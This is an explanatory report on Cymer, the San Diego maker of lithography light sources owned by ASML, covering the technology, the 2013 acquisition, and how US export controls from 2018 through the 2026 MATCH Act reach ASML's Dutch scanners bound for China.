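# Cymer, ASML's US light-source maker, and American control over Dutch lithography exports

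## What Cymer makes and how ASML came to own it, 1986 to 2013

Cymer, based in San Diego, California, makes light sources for lithography scanners, the machines that project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. ASML, the Dutch firm that dominates the scanner market, bought Cymer in 2013. American governments of both parties have worked to keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China. Because ASML assembles its scanners in the Netherlands, Washington has had to find legal grounds for controlling a Dutch product, and an American light source inside the machine is an obvious candidate. How much leverage it gives depends on what Cymer builds and on whether Washington secured anything when it let a foreign company buy the firm.

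### Why the light matters

Chipmakers build a chip in layers, repeating one cycle dozens of times. They coat the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive film, and load it into the scanner. The scanner shines light at a reticle, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer, and its optics project a shrunken image onto one small patch of the wafer after another. Chipmakers then develop the film, which leaves a stencil, and etch the pattern into the material underneath.

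The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. Engineers estimate the smallest printable feature, measured as half the distance from one line to the next, with the formula k₁ × λ / NA. Here λ is the wavelength, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics bring to the wafer. The factor k₁ depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25 for dense lines in a single exposure.

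Most scanners use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, with a wavelength of 248 or 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre). An immersion scanner is a 193-nanometre machine with water between the lens and the wafer. The water raises the maximum NA to about 1.35, so the smallest feature the machine can print in one exposure is roughly 36 nanometres. Chipmakers can print finer features on the same machine by splitting one layer's pattern across several exposures. This is called multi-patterning, and it takes more scanner time, requires extra etching and increases the risk of misalignment. The alternative is extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, at 13.5 nanometres, for which the formula gives a minimum feature size of about 10 nanometres at an NA of 0.33. Only ASML sells EUV scanners.

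The light source's power limits how fast a scanner prints. Photoresist needs a certain dose of energy, and a more powerful source delivers it sooner, so the scanner can move on to the next patch. If a source has the right wavelength but too little power, the scanner works but prints so slowly that the chipmaker loses money.

### How a DUV source works

DUV light comes from an excimer laser. According to Cymer's annual report for 2012 (*Form 10-K*), a 193-nanometre source starts with argon and fluorine in a discharge chamber. A short electrical pulse excites the gases, and their atoms pair up into molecules that exist only in this excited state, called "excited dimers" or excimers. After a few nanoseconds, the molecules break apart and release their energy as an intense pulse of ultraviolet light. Using krypton instead of argon gives 248-nanometre light. The laser repeats the cycle up to 6,000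 times a second.

A raw pulse spans too wide a band of wavelengths for fine printing, because a lens focuses each wavelength at a slightly different distance. Cymer solved this problem with a two-chamber design, introduced in 2003. The first chamber makes a weak beam with a very narrow band, and the second amplifies it without widening the band. By 2012 Cymer's main model for immersion scanners, the XLR 600ix, used a ring-shaped amplifier as its second stage and produced up to 90 watts, or about 15 thousandths of a joule per pulse.

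The discharge chambers and some of the optics in these lasers wear out after long use and need replacing. This made servicing a bigger business for Cymer than new lasers. Servicing means installing, repairing, calibrating, updating and supplying parts for a machine already delivered. In 2012 Cymer took in $325.0 million from contracts and service agreements and $46.6 million from replacement parts and refurbishment, compared with $137.2 million from new DUV sources. Under its OnPulse contracts, customers paid according to the number of pulses they used, while Cymer supplied parts, sent engineers and monitored the lasers continuously. A chipmaker therefore needs the light-source maker, or somebody able to copy its parts, for as long as its DUV scanner runs.

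### How an EUV source works, and who makes it

An EUV source makes its light from hot tin. A generator shoots molten droplets through a vacuum chamber, about 50,000 a second in current machines. A small laser pulse shapes each droplet into a better target, then a much stronger pulse from a carbon dioxide laser heats the tin until its atoms shed electrons and form a plasma. The excited tin ions emit light at 13.5 nanometres, which a mirror collects and focuses through an aperture into the scanner.

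Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the beam travels in a vacuum and the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses. Because the plasma chamber connects directly to the scanner's vacuum chamber, the engineers of the two have to coordinate their designs closely. heise online's *EUV Lithography* lists contamination from tin splatter among the reasons EUV took years to become ready for production.

Only part of the EUV light source is made in San Diego. The lasers and amplifiers come from Trumpf and the optics from Zeiss, both German companies, heise online reports. Cymer did its EUV research and development in San Diego, along with assembly, integration and testing, but it bought many modules and subassemblies for its light sources. It described their content as "highly outsourced" without giving a figure. This supply chain is inconsistent with a 2026 comment on Hacker News, a technology forum,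 that Cymer completely designs, develops and manufactures the EUV light source in California. California remains the centre of development, and ASML's engineers demonstrated their most powerful source yet near San Diego.

DUV production was more concentrated. Cymer built its DUV light sources and most of their replacement parts in San Diego, and it warned investors that it might not find other capacity if a major disruption hit the site. A smaller plant in South Korea refurbished discharge chambers for customers in the region, and field offices in China, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore and Taiwan serviced machines in use. This was the layout in 2012, and ASML may have moved work since.

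### From a laser start-up to the EUV problem

Robert Akins co-founded Cymer in 1986 and still ran it in 2012. The business grew quickly a decade after its founding, when chipmakers moved to DUV light and needed lasers that could run in a factory. Cymer supplied 248-nanometre sources for volume production from 1996. In its annual report for 2004, Cymer listed all three makers of DUV scanners (ASML, Canon and Nikon) as customers. It also listed the Chinese chipmaker SMIC among the buyers of scanners that contained its lasers. By October 2012, about 3,750 Cymer systems were installed in chip factories. Its sources made up a substantial majority of those in use worldwide, and its only DUV competitor was Gigaphoton of Japan.

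American public laboratories did much of the early engineering on EUV, largely with private money, and Cymer was not the main actor. In March 1997 EUV LLC, a consortium led by Intel with Motorola and AMD, signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA, a contract under which a federal laboratory works with a private partner) with three Energy Department laboratories, Lawrence Livermore, Sandia and Lawrence Berkeley (Schacht and McLoughlin, *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology*, 1998). The companies agreed to pay the full cost of the development work, $250 million over three years (Semiconductor Digest, *Industry funds DOE lithography development*, 1997). ASML joined in June 1999 (Photonics Online, *ASML Joins EUV-LLC Team*, 1999), which gave it access to the programme well before it owned Cymer. Micron, Infineon and IBM also became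 members. The partners assembled the first full-scale EUV tool at Sandia's California site, according to Sandia Lab News.

Turning that research into a product required a bright enough light source. Cymer's research spending rose from $89.2 million in 2010 to $187.7 million in 2012, more than it earned that year from selling new light sources of both kinds. It had delivered six pilot EUV sources, all to ASML. Cymer told investors that delays had put it behind schedule and that it might not introduce commercial EUV systems on time, or at all.

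ASML was hardly better placed. It had shown that its EUV scanners could print fine patterns, and in 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to put €1.38 billion into its research on next-generation machines. ASML (2012) acknowledged in its results that October that the light source was limiting the scanners' productivity. The sources at customers' plants ran at up to 11 watts, enough for seven wafers an hour, but volume production required 105 watts.

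### The purchase

On 17 October 2012 ASML (2012) announced that it would buy Cymer for cash and shares then worth €1.95 billion, a premium of 61 per cent over Cymer's average share price of the previous 30 days. It said it wanted to accelerate EUV. The two companies had already worked together on the EUV light source for more than a year, and a merger would put their engineers under one management.

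They reported 30 watts of sustained power in the laboratory. The trade site Optics.org, in *ASML to buy Cymer in €1.95BN deal* (2012), gave 50 watts as the best result so far and 30 as the best under "production conditions". Both figures were far below the target set for 2014.

Reuters reported in February 2026 that ASML's EUV sources now deliver 600 watts, about 55 times what customers had in 2012, and that researchers near San Diego had run one at 1,000 watts. They doubled the droplets to about 100,000 a second and shaped each with two small laser pulses, where current machines use one. Michael Purvis, ASML's lead technologist for the source, told Reuters that the system met the same requirements it would face at a customer's plant. *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (Van Gerven, 2026) treats the system as a proof of concept rather than a product, and ASML expects the faster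 machines at the end of the decade.

| EUV source | Power | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|
| At customers, October 2012 | 11 W | 7 |
| Sustained in the laboratory, October 2012 | 30 W | 18 |
| Target for 2014 production | 105 W | 69 |
| Current machines, February 2026 | 600 W | 220 |
| Demonstrated near San Diego, reported February 2026 | 1,000 W | 330 (expected by 2030) |

In the 2012 figures, each additional 1.5 watts or so of source power added one wafer an hour. The gain per watt is smaller now, partly because a brighter source doesn't shorten the time needed to move and align wafers.

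The purchase had to pass two American reviews before it could close. The Justice Department examined its effect on competition, because Cymer also supplied lasers to ASML's rivals Nikon and Canon, and was still asking for more information in December 2012 (ASML, 2012). The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies that screens foreign purchases for national security risks, finished first. On 3 January 2013 it told the companies that it had no unresolved national security concerns. ASML had met more resistance in 2001, when CFIUS opened a 45-day review of its purchase of Silicon Valley Group, another American lithography company (ASML, *ASM Lithography, Silicon Valley Group confirm CFIUS to conduct 45-day review*, 2001).

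Cymer's shareholders approved the sale in February. Japan's competition authority approved it at the start of May, after the US Justice Department and other authorities had done so (ASML, 2013). South Korea gave the last approval on 26 May, and ASML announced on 30 May 2013 that the merger was complete (ASML, 2013).

### Did Washington attach export limits?

People online often claim that the American government allowed the sale only on condition that ASML accept limits on its exports. The Hacker News commenter who placed the whole EUV source in California also linked the purchase to "export control agreements". Another commenter there attributed American control to the Energy Department, claiming that its research agreements with Cymer give it lasting influence over the technology.

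No known public document supports the claim. Cymer's annual report, written weeks after the CFIUS decision, reports the outcome of the review but mentions no commitment on exports. The commitments ASML publicised were about competition. It said it would run Cymer's commercial operations as an independent division and keep supplying every customer at arm's length.

The merger agreement, which Law Insider hosts, allowed for the possibility that ASML might negotiate a "national security risk mitigation agreement" with CFIUS. But ASML did not have to accept terms affecting its own businesses, as distinct from Cymer's, in order to win approval. That exemption would have covered a promise about where ASML could sell scanners built in the Netherlands, though ASML could still have volunteered one.

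ASML could still have made a private commitment, perhaps about the security of Cymer's technology, because CFIUS keeps its mitigation agreements confidential and can declare that no concerns remain after a buyer has signed one. The much larger claim, that ASML accepted an export condition on its scanners, so far rests on forum comments.

ASML and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory worked together under a cooperative research and development agreement after the Cymer purchase, using the laboratory's computer models to simulate tin plasma, I-Connect007 reported. This joint research is not evidence that the 2013 sale carried a condition involving the Energy Department.

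Washington did not need a special agreement to control Cymer's exports from San Diego, because they were already subject to American rules before ASML bought the company. Cymer told investors in early 2013 that compliance had "not been difficult", but that changes to the rules could make it difficult or impossible to ship its products to many countries. After the sale, Cymer remained an American company under a Dutch parent. GO-Biz's *California Competes Grant Agreement* (2022), a contract between California's business development office and ASML's American subsidiaries, lists Cymer LLC as a Nevada company. Its exports from California remain subject to American law regardless of who owns it.

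## How US law reaches a machine assembled in the Netherlands, 2018 to 2024

Cymer's products remain subject to American export law after they leave San Diego, but ASML ships its finished scanners from the Netherlands as Dutch goods. To control the scanners, the US government has relied on the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover exports of goods and technology with both civil and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the regulations.

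An exporter first has to check whether an item is "subject to the EAR", meaning that BIS has jurisdiction over it. If it is, the exporter then checks whether any provision requires a licence for that item, destination and buyer. Many goods are subject to the EAR but need no licence. US law reaches ASML's business by four routes, which depend on Cymer to very different degrees.

### Parts made in San Diego

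The simplest basis for US jurisdiction is an item's American origin. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, as in force in April 2026, the regulations apply to "all U.S. origin items wherever located". A discharge chamber that Cymer builds in San Diego therefore stays under American jurisdiction in a Dutch warehouse, and ASML can't avoid a licence requirement for China by sending the chamber through a third country. An American part shipped on its own is covered regardless of its value.

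This route depends on Cymer's location, because if ASML built the same chamber in the Netherlands, it would be a foreign product and BIS would need one of the other routes to control it. The rule matters most for servicing, which needs a steady supply of replacement parts.

### The de minimis rule

Once ASML builds an American part into a scanner, the legal test applies to the whole machine. The de minimis rule brings a foreign-made product under the EAR when its share of controlled US content passes a threshold. The usual threshold for China is 25 per cent, and for a few embargoed countries it is 10 per cent.

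Suppose, with invented figures, that ASML sells a scanner to a Chinese chipmaker for €60 million and that it contains €18 million of American parts. Only parts that would themselves need a licence for China count as controlled content. If €6 million of the American parts could go to China freely, €12 million remains:

€12 million ÷ €60 million = 20 per cent

Controlled American parts make up less than 25 per cent of the scanner's value, so this rule gives BIS no jurisdiction, even though all American parts together make up 30 per cent. At a threshold of 0 per cent, the rule covers the same scanner, and even one whose only controlled American part is worth €1,000. It does not cover a scanner with no controlled American parts.

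BIS can therefore push a machine over the threshold without anyone changing the machine. If it began to require licences for the other €6 million of parts, the count would rise to €18 million, or 30 per cent. Blacklisting one Chinese buyer wouldn't have this effect, because the calculation excludes controls based on the buyer's identity or intended use of the product.

ASML owns Cymer and could charge itself a low price for light sources, but the de minimis rule requires a fair market price when supplier and manufacturer are affiliated. The rule counts what ships with a machine, such as parts and software, but not the technology used to design or produce it. Cymer's contribution to the percentage therefore depends on where it builds its hardware, and its inventions add nothing. A light source built in San Diego would seem to qualify as content, since the scanner can't work without it and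 ASML sells the two together, but it would not count if it needed no licence for China. The regulations classify goods by type and do not name Cymer, so its contribution has to be inferred.

### The foreign direct product rule

The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) brings a foreign-made item under the EAR because of the American technology, software or equipment used to make it, regardless of the percentage of US content in the item. The item may be the "direct product" of listed US technology or software, or it may come from a factory whose essential equipment is itself such a product, even if that equipment was built outside the United States. BIS has written several versions of the rule, each for a particular combination of goods, destinations and buyers.

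The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) covers direct products of listed US technology wherever they are made. If a scanner were the direct product of listed Cymer technology, it would still be covered after a move of the San Diego factory to Europe. The rule could equally apply because of another American company's technology, even if none of Cymer's were involved.

The exemption for products with less than 25 per cent US content belongs to the de minimis rule, so a scanner below that threshold can still come under an FDPR. News coverage often confuses the two rules. For example, Van Gerven (2023), in *New US export restrictions sideline Dutch government*, writes that the FDPR had not affected ASML because products with less than 25 per cent US content were exempt.

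### American people and companies

The fourth route is a BIS restriction on what "US persons", a term that covers American citizens, permanent residents and companies, may do to support the production of advanced chips in China. The restriction can apply even when the goods are outside the EAR. An American engineer at ASML could break the rule by helping to ship or service a wholly Dutch machine that the engineer knew was for a restricted use.

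Cymer is a US person because it is an American company, regardless of its location or technology. ASML's American engineers would be US persons even if ASML had never bought Cymer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) narrowed the restriction on US persons by adding an exclusion for companies with headquarters in the United States or listed partner countries, provided that no company from China or another arms-embargoed country holds a majority stake. The Netherlands is a listed partner, so the restriction has probably mattered much less to ASML since the exclusion took effect in November 2023.

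### The EUV machine that never shipped

The 25 per cent threshold hindered Washington's first attempt to stop an ASML sale to China. In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to send an EUV scanner to a Chinese customer, which Nikkei and others identified as the chipmaker SMIC. American officials then looked for a way to block the sale outright, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* (January 2020). The Commerce Department audited the EUV machine, and one person familiar with the audit told Reuters that the machine's American content didn't reach 25 per cent.

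This is the best public evidence on how much leverage American parts gave Washington under the ordinary rule, though it comes from one anonymous source. Reuters put the machine's price at $150 million. If the auditors used a similar figure, the controlled American content, including anything from Cymer, was worth no more than a quarter of that, or $37.5 million. The German lasers and optics in the EUV source may partly explain why the share wasn't higher. The calculation ignores parts that need no licence, so the machine's total American content could have been higher.

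The administration had no legal power to stop the sale, so it tried to persuade the Dutch government to do so. Defence officials from the two countries met several times to discuss the security risks. During a visit to the Netherlands in June 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to block the sale. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, Deputy National Security Advisor Charles Kupperman raised the issue with Dutch officials, and Rutte received an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology.

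ASML's licence had expired unused on 30 June. The Dutch government did not grant a new one within the eight weeks it normally takes to consider a renewal. ASML was still waiting for a decision on a new application when Reuters published its account. The Dutch foreign ministry declined to discuss the case and said that the government had sovereign discretion over such licences.

*The U.S. reportedly wants the Netherlands to stop fixing advanced chipmaking tools* (Lim, 2024) attributes the end of EUV sales to American rules imposed in 2019. Reuters' more detailed account suggests that the Dutch made the decision under American pressure. If a US rule had already barred the sale, officials would have had little need for an audit or at least four rounds of talks. The failed audit did suggest a remedy, and by late 2019 the Commerce Department was considering a lower threshold for some cases.

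### From American rules to Dutch ones, 2022 and 2023

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued broad controls on China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. It added some chipmaking tools to its control list and imposed the limits on US persons. It also wrote two new FDPRs. According to BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), these covered advanced computing items and supercomputers. Neither was aimed at scanners assembled in the Netherlands.

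Companies objected that Washington was acting alone. One commenter told BIS that no ally had placed similar limits on its own citizens. Many warned that foreign manufacturers would "design out" American parts to avoid the EAR, which would hurt American suppliers and make the controls less effective over time. BIS replied that it was still seeking multilateral agreement but that national security sometimes required it to act first.

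The US was meanwhile pressing for limits on ASML's DUV scanners. In late January 2023, news organisations reported an understanding between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, where Nikon also makes DUV machines. The governments published no details at the time. The understanding itself gave neither the US nor the Dutch government new legal power over ASML. The company said the agreement still had to be "implemented into legislation which will take time" (Meyer, 2023, *Pivotal chipmaking player ASML is about to help the U.S. stymie Chinese*). ASML did not take part in the talks, which its chief executive, Peter Wennink, called "geopolitical, not geobusiness".

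The Dutch government announced its rules that June. They required licences for immersion scanners with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or better, which meant the NXT:2000i and later models. Overlay is a measure of how accurately a machine lines up one chip layer with another, and good overlay is essential for multi-patterning. The rules left out the older NXT:1980Di, whose overlay Van Gerven gives as 1.6 nanometres or better.

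### The zero threshold

BIS filled the gap four months later, in October 2023, with a rule covering immersion scanners with an overlay "greater than 1.50 nm but less than or equal to 2.4nm". For these machines, BIS wrote, "there is no de minimis level" when the buyer will use them to develop or produce advanced chips, which include logic chips at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below.

The band began exactly where the Dutch controls stopped. BIS did not need a zero threshold for the NXT:2000i, because ASML already needed a Dutch licence to export it. Under the rule, the zero threshold would not apply if the exporting country "has the item listed on its export control list". In that case, the agency explained, "BIS does not need to impose additional controls".

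Officials had considered this lower threshold in 2019, and it now applied to a narrow class of machines and uses. In the invented example, the 20 per cent scanner would now need an American licence only if the buyer made advanced chips. Wennink told analysts that the NXT:1980 was "off limits for a handful of fabs" but that most of ASML's Chinese customers could still buy it without a licence.

A zero threshold also changes the incentive to design out American parts, because ASML gains nothing by cutting controlled content from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. It would have to remove all controlled content to take a scanner outside the rule. For a DUV scanner, that would mean giving up lasers from San Diego if they count as controlled content.

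Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government retakes export control over ASML's fab tools* suggests that Cymer's light sources might be the American technology that brought the NXT:1970i and 1980i under US control, but describes this as speculation. ASML did treat the machines as needing American licences, which implies that they contained some controlled US content. Under a zero threshold, though, any controlled American part would have been enough, so the licence requirement doesn't show that Cymer's light sources were the reason.

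Washington still needed Dutch help with machines that ASML had already delivered. In April 2024 BIS head Alan Estevez and other American officials prepared to visit the Netherlands. Lim reports that the administration wanted the Dutch government to order companies to stop servicing sensitive equipment that Chinese customers had bought before the Dutch controls applied.

In September 2024 the Dutch government took over licensing for the NXT:1970i and 1980i by adding the machines to its own control list. BIS dates the listing to 9 September. Under the American rule, the listing ended the zero threshold for exports from the Netherlands. ASML, citing the American provision, announced that it would now apply for licences to the Dutch government "rather than the U.S. government". It called this a "technical change" and expected no financial effect. The ordinary 25 per cent threshold still applied,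 so BIS would keep jurisdiction over a scanner whose controlled American content exceeded it.

The table shows which government's licence ASML needed to ship each type of scanner from the Netherlands to China.

| Scanner | Early 2023 | Late November 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | Dutch | Dutch | Dutch |
| NXT:2000i and later immersion models | None | Dutch | Dutch |
| NXT:1970i and 1980i | None | American, if the buyer would use it for advanced chips | Dutch |

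The American claim lasted about ten months. It seems to have worked mainly as a stopgap, and perhaps as pressure, because the Dutch government could end American licensing of a Dutch product at any time, but only by imposing its own export controls on it.

### One chip is enough

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claimed much broader jurisdiction in the rules it issued on 2 December 2024. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), a law firm's summary, counts eight new and eight revised entries on the control list. For ASML, the important change was a new foreign direct product rule (FDPR) for chipmaking equipment bound for China and other arms-embargoed countries. It covers advanced lithography scanners and equipment for etching, deposition and other steps.

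Under this FDPR, a foreign-made machine is subject to the EAR if it contains a chip and the factory that made, tested or packaged that chip used equipment derived from listed American technology. Because American tools are common in chip factories around the world, BIS told exporters to presume that "any integrated circuit has been produced using at least one U.S. tool". A single chip anywhere in the scanner is therefore a warning sign that the exporter has to resolve before shipping.

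Modern scanners contain many electronic components, so in practice the US claim of jurisdiction covers every model on the list. Since December 2024, American jurisdiction over ASML's advanced scanners has therefore not depended on Cymer. It would still apply if ASML bought its lasers from Japan and closed the San Diego plant.

BIS paired this claim with an exemption for allies. Equipment covered by the new FDPR needs no American licence if a company ships it from a listed country, unless the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or another embargoed country. The list includes the Netherlands and Japan. A companion FDPR, which targets particular Chinese companies and advanced chip factories, has a similar exemption. BIS justified that one on the grounds that the listed governments belong to multilateral export control groups and "have the authority to control key SME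 [semiconductor manufacturing equipment] items of concern". Under these exemptions, ASML could keep shipping from the Netherlands with only Dutch licences.

The exemption depends on where a machine is shipped from as well as where the company is headquartered. BIS put scanners in the NXT:1970i and 1980i class under the companion rule. ASML needs no American licence to ship one of these from the Netherlands to a restricted Chinese buyer, but it does need one to ship the same machine from a country outside a designated group of close partners.

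The exemption from the main FDPR removes the licence requirement, but a Dutch scanner with a suitable chip inside remains subject to the EAR when it is bound for China. To require American licences, BIS would have to take the Netherlands off the list of exempt countries. It would also have to withdraw a separate exclusion for equipment shipped from countries with equivalent controls, or decide that the Dutch controls were not equivalent. It could do all this without finding more American content or invoking Cymer. The obstacle would be political, since the Dutch government has been Washington's partner in these controls. In January 2025 Prime Minister Dick Schoof told Bloomberg, in *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025), that the two countries were "aligned" on China policy, that the Biden administration had "pushed very hard", and that he expected the same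 from Donald Trump.

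## The MATCH Act and control through components, 2025 to December 2026

Schoof expected pressure from Trump, but by 2026 Congress was also applying pressure. Legislators focused first on a gap in the December 2024 rules, which exempted most equipment shipped from the Netherlands and Japan, while American toolmakers competing for the same Chinese customers needed the Commerce Department's permission. The House select committee on China argued in an October 2025 report that American toolmakers therefore faced limits that allied ones did not. If a foreign machine can replace the American one, the American company loses the sale under such a control and China still gets its equipment.

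In April 2026 members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. It would give allies a deadline to match American controls on chipmaking equipment and apply American controls to the exports of any ally that missed it. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, sponsored the House bill, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the China committee, co-sponsored it. The Republican Pete Ricketts introduced a companion bill in the Senate, where its co-sponsors included the Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer.

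### From a list of machines to American control

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), as introduced on 2 April, would give the Commerce and State Departments 60 days to list the most important equipment. A machine or component would qualify if the United States could bring it under the EAR and if no "country of concern", a group that includes China and Russia, made a comparable product in high volume. The list would have to include every immersion scanner, "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". Dutch and American rules had both distinguished between immersion scanners by overlay, and the bill would end that distinction.

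The departments would also list factories, including plants in China that make advanced chips and any plant that Huawei, the chipmaker Hua Hong or a Chinese toolmaker has ever owned or controlled. The bill largely exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China.

As soon as the act became law, American officials would begin negotiating with allied governments, asking each for two kinds of control. A countrywide control would stop listed equipment from going anywhere in China, so nobody would have to determine how a particular buyer planned to use it. A control on listed factories would apply to fewer destinations but cover almost any item subject to American law, including ordinary parts, as well as the servicing of machines already installed.

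After 150 days, the departments would have to certify to Congress that every ally that makes such equipment had adopted both controls, or name the allies that had not. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards matching controls. Without the certification, they would have to issue regulations that extended American control to listed equipment from the named countries and banned exports from those countries to the listed factories.

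The legal basis for this would be easy to find for a scanner. Under the bill, American controls can reach a foreign product if it has any controlled American content or contains a chip presumed to have been made with American technology. BIS had already used versions of both tests, so the larger change is that Congress would require the agencies to act on them.

### Controlling a scanner through its light source

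The House bill would let the agencies claim jurisdiction over a foreign machine and control it directly, control it by "restricting the end-uses of essential components" already under American jurisdiction, or do both. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) has an equivalent clause.

Cymer's light sources, built in San Diego, fit the description well, although neither clause mentions the company. They are American in origin, and a scanner can't print without one. Under this method, BIS might require a licence to send ASML a DUV light source for a scanner going to a restricted Chinese customer. ASML could still fit Cymer's sources in machines for Taiwan or South Korea. If it put one in a machine for a listed Chinese factory without a licence, it would break the terms under which the source was exported.

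Under an end-use restriction, the light source's share of the scanner's price would not matter, because the restriction depends on whether ASML can finish the machine without the part. If the invented €60 million scanner used earlier to explain the de minimis rule had a €3 million light source, the source alone would make up 5 per cent of the value, far below the ordinary 25 per cent threshold. The restriction could still stop the sale.

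Control through components could fail if ASML changed suppliers. ASML would have a strong reason to try lasers from Gigaphoton, Cymer's Japanese rival, in scanners bound for China. Even then, US agencies could still claim jurisdiction over the whole machine.

The component method has a practical advantage over a direct claim. If ASML ignored an American claim over a Dutch scanner, Washington would have to punish the company after the machine had left. With a component, Washington can refuse the licence before the part leaves California. Control over an American export is also easier to defend legally than control over a Dutch one, although the effect on ASML's sale would be the same.

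Baumgartner's later drafts come closer to naming Cymer's product. In April he offered a rewritten version in committee, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). It would require the agencies to assess whether certain components, such as "deep ultraviolet light sources", optics, lasers and the electrostatic chucks that hold wafers in place, count as "key chokepoint" equipment.

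The agencies could decide that light sources don't qualify, but they would then have to explain their method to Congress and certify that the government had no information to the contrary. That would be hard to certify, which would push officials towards listing light sources.

Listing would affect Cymer even if the Netherlands did everything Washington asked. All versions of the act require countrywide controls on listed equipment of American origin, and they define equipment to include components. A listed light source would therefore need a licence to go from San Diego to any Chinese-owned factory in China, and the agencies would normally refuse the licence. Whether the listing also covered every replacement discharge chamber would depend on how the agencies wrote the list.

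The rewritten House text qualifies this duty by not directing the agencies to impose unilateral controls where an ally's controls lack "the same practical effect". If Japan left Gigaphoton free to sell to China, American officials could cite the clause as a reason not to restrict Cymer's direct sales. Another clause forbids officials to use the deadline extension in a way that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied companies. Both provisions reflect the commercial grievance behind the act as well as its security purpose.

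### What changed between the drafts

Baumgartner's April rewrite gave allies more time and the agencies more discretion. In June he offered much the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

| Provision | House and Senate bills as introduced, April 2026 | Rewritten House text, April and June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
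| Time to list equipment and factories | 60 days | 90 days |
| Time for allies to match | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Licences to export listed equipment | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at listed factories | Licence required, policy of denial | Licence required |

Under a policy of denial, officials refuse licence applications. A presumption of denial is slightly less strict, because an applicant with a strong case might still get a licence.

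Full extensions would narrow the gap between the two deadlines from 90 days to 60. If the president signed the act on 20 December 2026, the 150-day deadline would fall on 19 May 2027 and the 240-day deadline on 17 August. With the full extensions, they would fall on 17 August and 16 October. Timing matters because Chinese buyers can stockpile machines while governments negotiate, a risk the drafters acknowledged in every version.

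The provisions on servicing changed the most. All the House texts define servicing to include remote diagnosis, software updates, training and troubleshooting as well as repairs, so work at a listed factory under Cymer's OnPulse contracts would fall well within the definition. The April bill would have ended that work. The main clauses of the rewritten text require only a licence, with no presumption that officials will refuse it.

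The presumption of denial seems to apply only to exports, because the main clauses of the rewritten text consistently separate exports from servicing. A reporting clause is less clear. It requires officials to certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard", directly after a clause about the presumption for exports, so it could be read as applying the presumption to servicing too.

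In other respects, the rewritten text is tougher. It specifically mentions removing the licence exemptions that allies now have under the EAR, which would bring ASML's Dutch exports back under American licensing. It also points the agencies to General Prohibition 10, an existing rule that bars anyone from knowingly selling, using or servicing an item involved in an export violation. If a Cymer light source reached a listed factory in breach of an end-use restriction, an engineer who knew this and repaired the scanner could commit a second violation. BIS would write to the heads of foreign companies that make listed equipment, setting out the new obligations and penalties.

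The rewritten text no longer explicitly covers every immersion scanner. It uses classification numbers from the American control list instead, which makes its effect on the oldest models harder to determine.

### Into the defence bill

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, so legislators often try to attach bills to it that might not pass alone. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* on a move to add three export-control measures aimed at China: the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. The last two deal with finished AI chips.

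By mid-October, the full House had passed its defence bill, while the Senate's version was the one its Armed Services Committee had approved, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). It is unclear whether either bill then contained the MATCH Act, or whether the House had adopted Baumgartner's June wording. The Senate had sent Ricketts's bill to its Banking Committee, so the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, had a say over adding it to the final package.

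Scott agreed on 3 December. Politico, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), called this "a significant endorsement" and reported that he had signalled support for the group of chip bills for the first time. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three measures, and Scott's was the last approval needed.

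Faisal also wrote that the compromise on the MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to match American controls. Companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, but servicing would not be banned outright. If this account is right, negotiators took the shorter deadline from the bills as introduced and the looser servicing rule from the rewritten House text. Faisal was writing for a small technology site and relied partly on Bloomberg's reporting. Congressional leaders had not yet released the final wording.

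On 6 December 2026, the MATCH Act was not law but had a clear path into a bill that Congress almost always passes. Control through components had a good chance of surviving, because the House and Senate had both included it from the start. The reference to DUV light sources was less certain to survive. If negotiators dropped it, the agencies could still list light sources on their own initiative.

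### Who decides on Dutch exports

The Dutch government opposed the bill for months before the defence package took shape. In June, ministers were in Washington for the second time in a short period to discuss the bill, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). After talks with his American counterpart, trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma was mainly irritated by the new attempt to force other countries to stop exporting to China.

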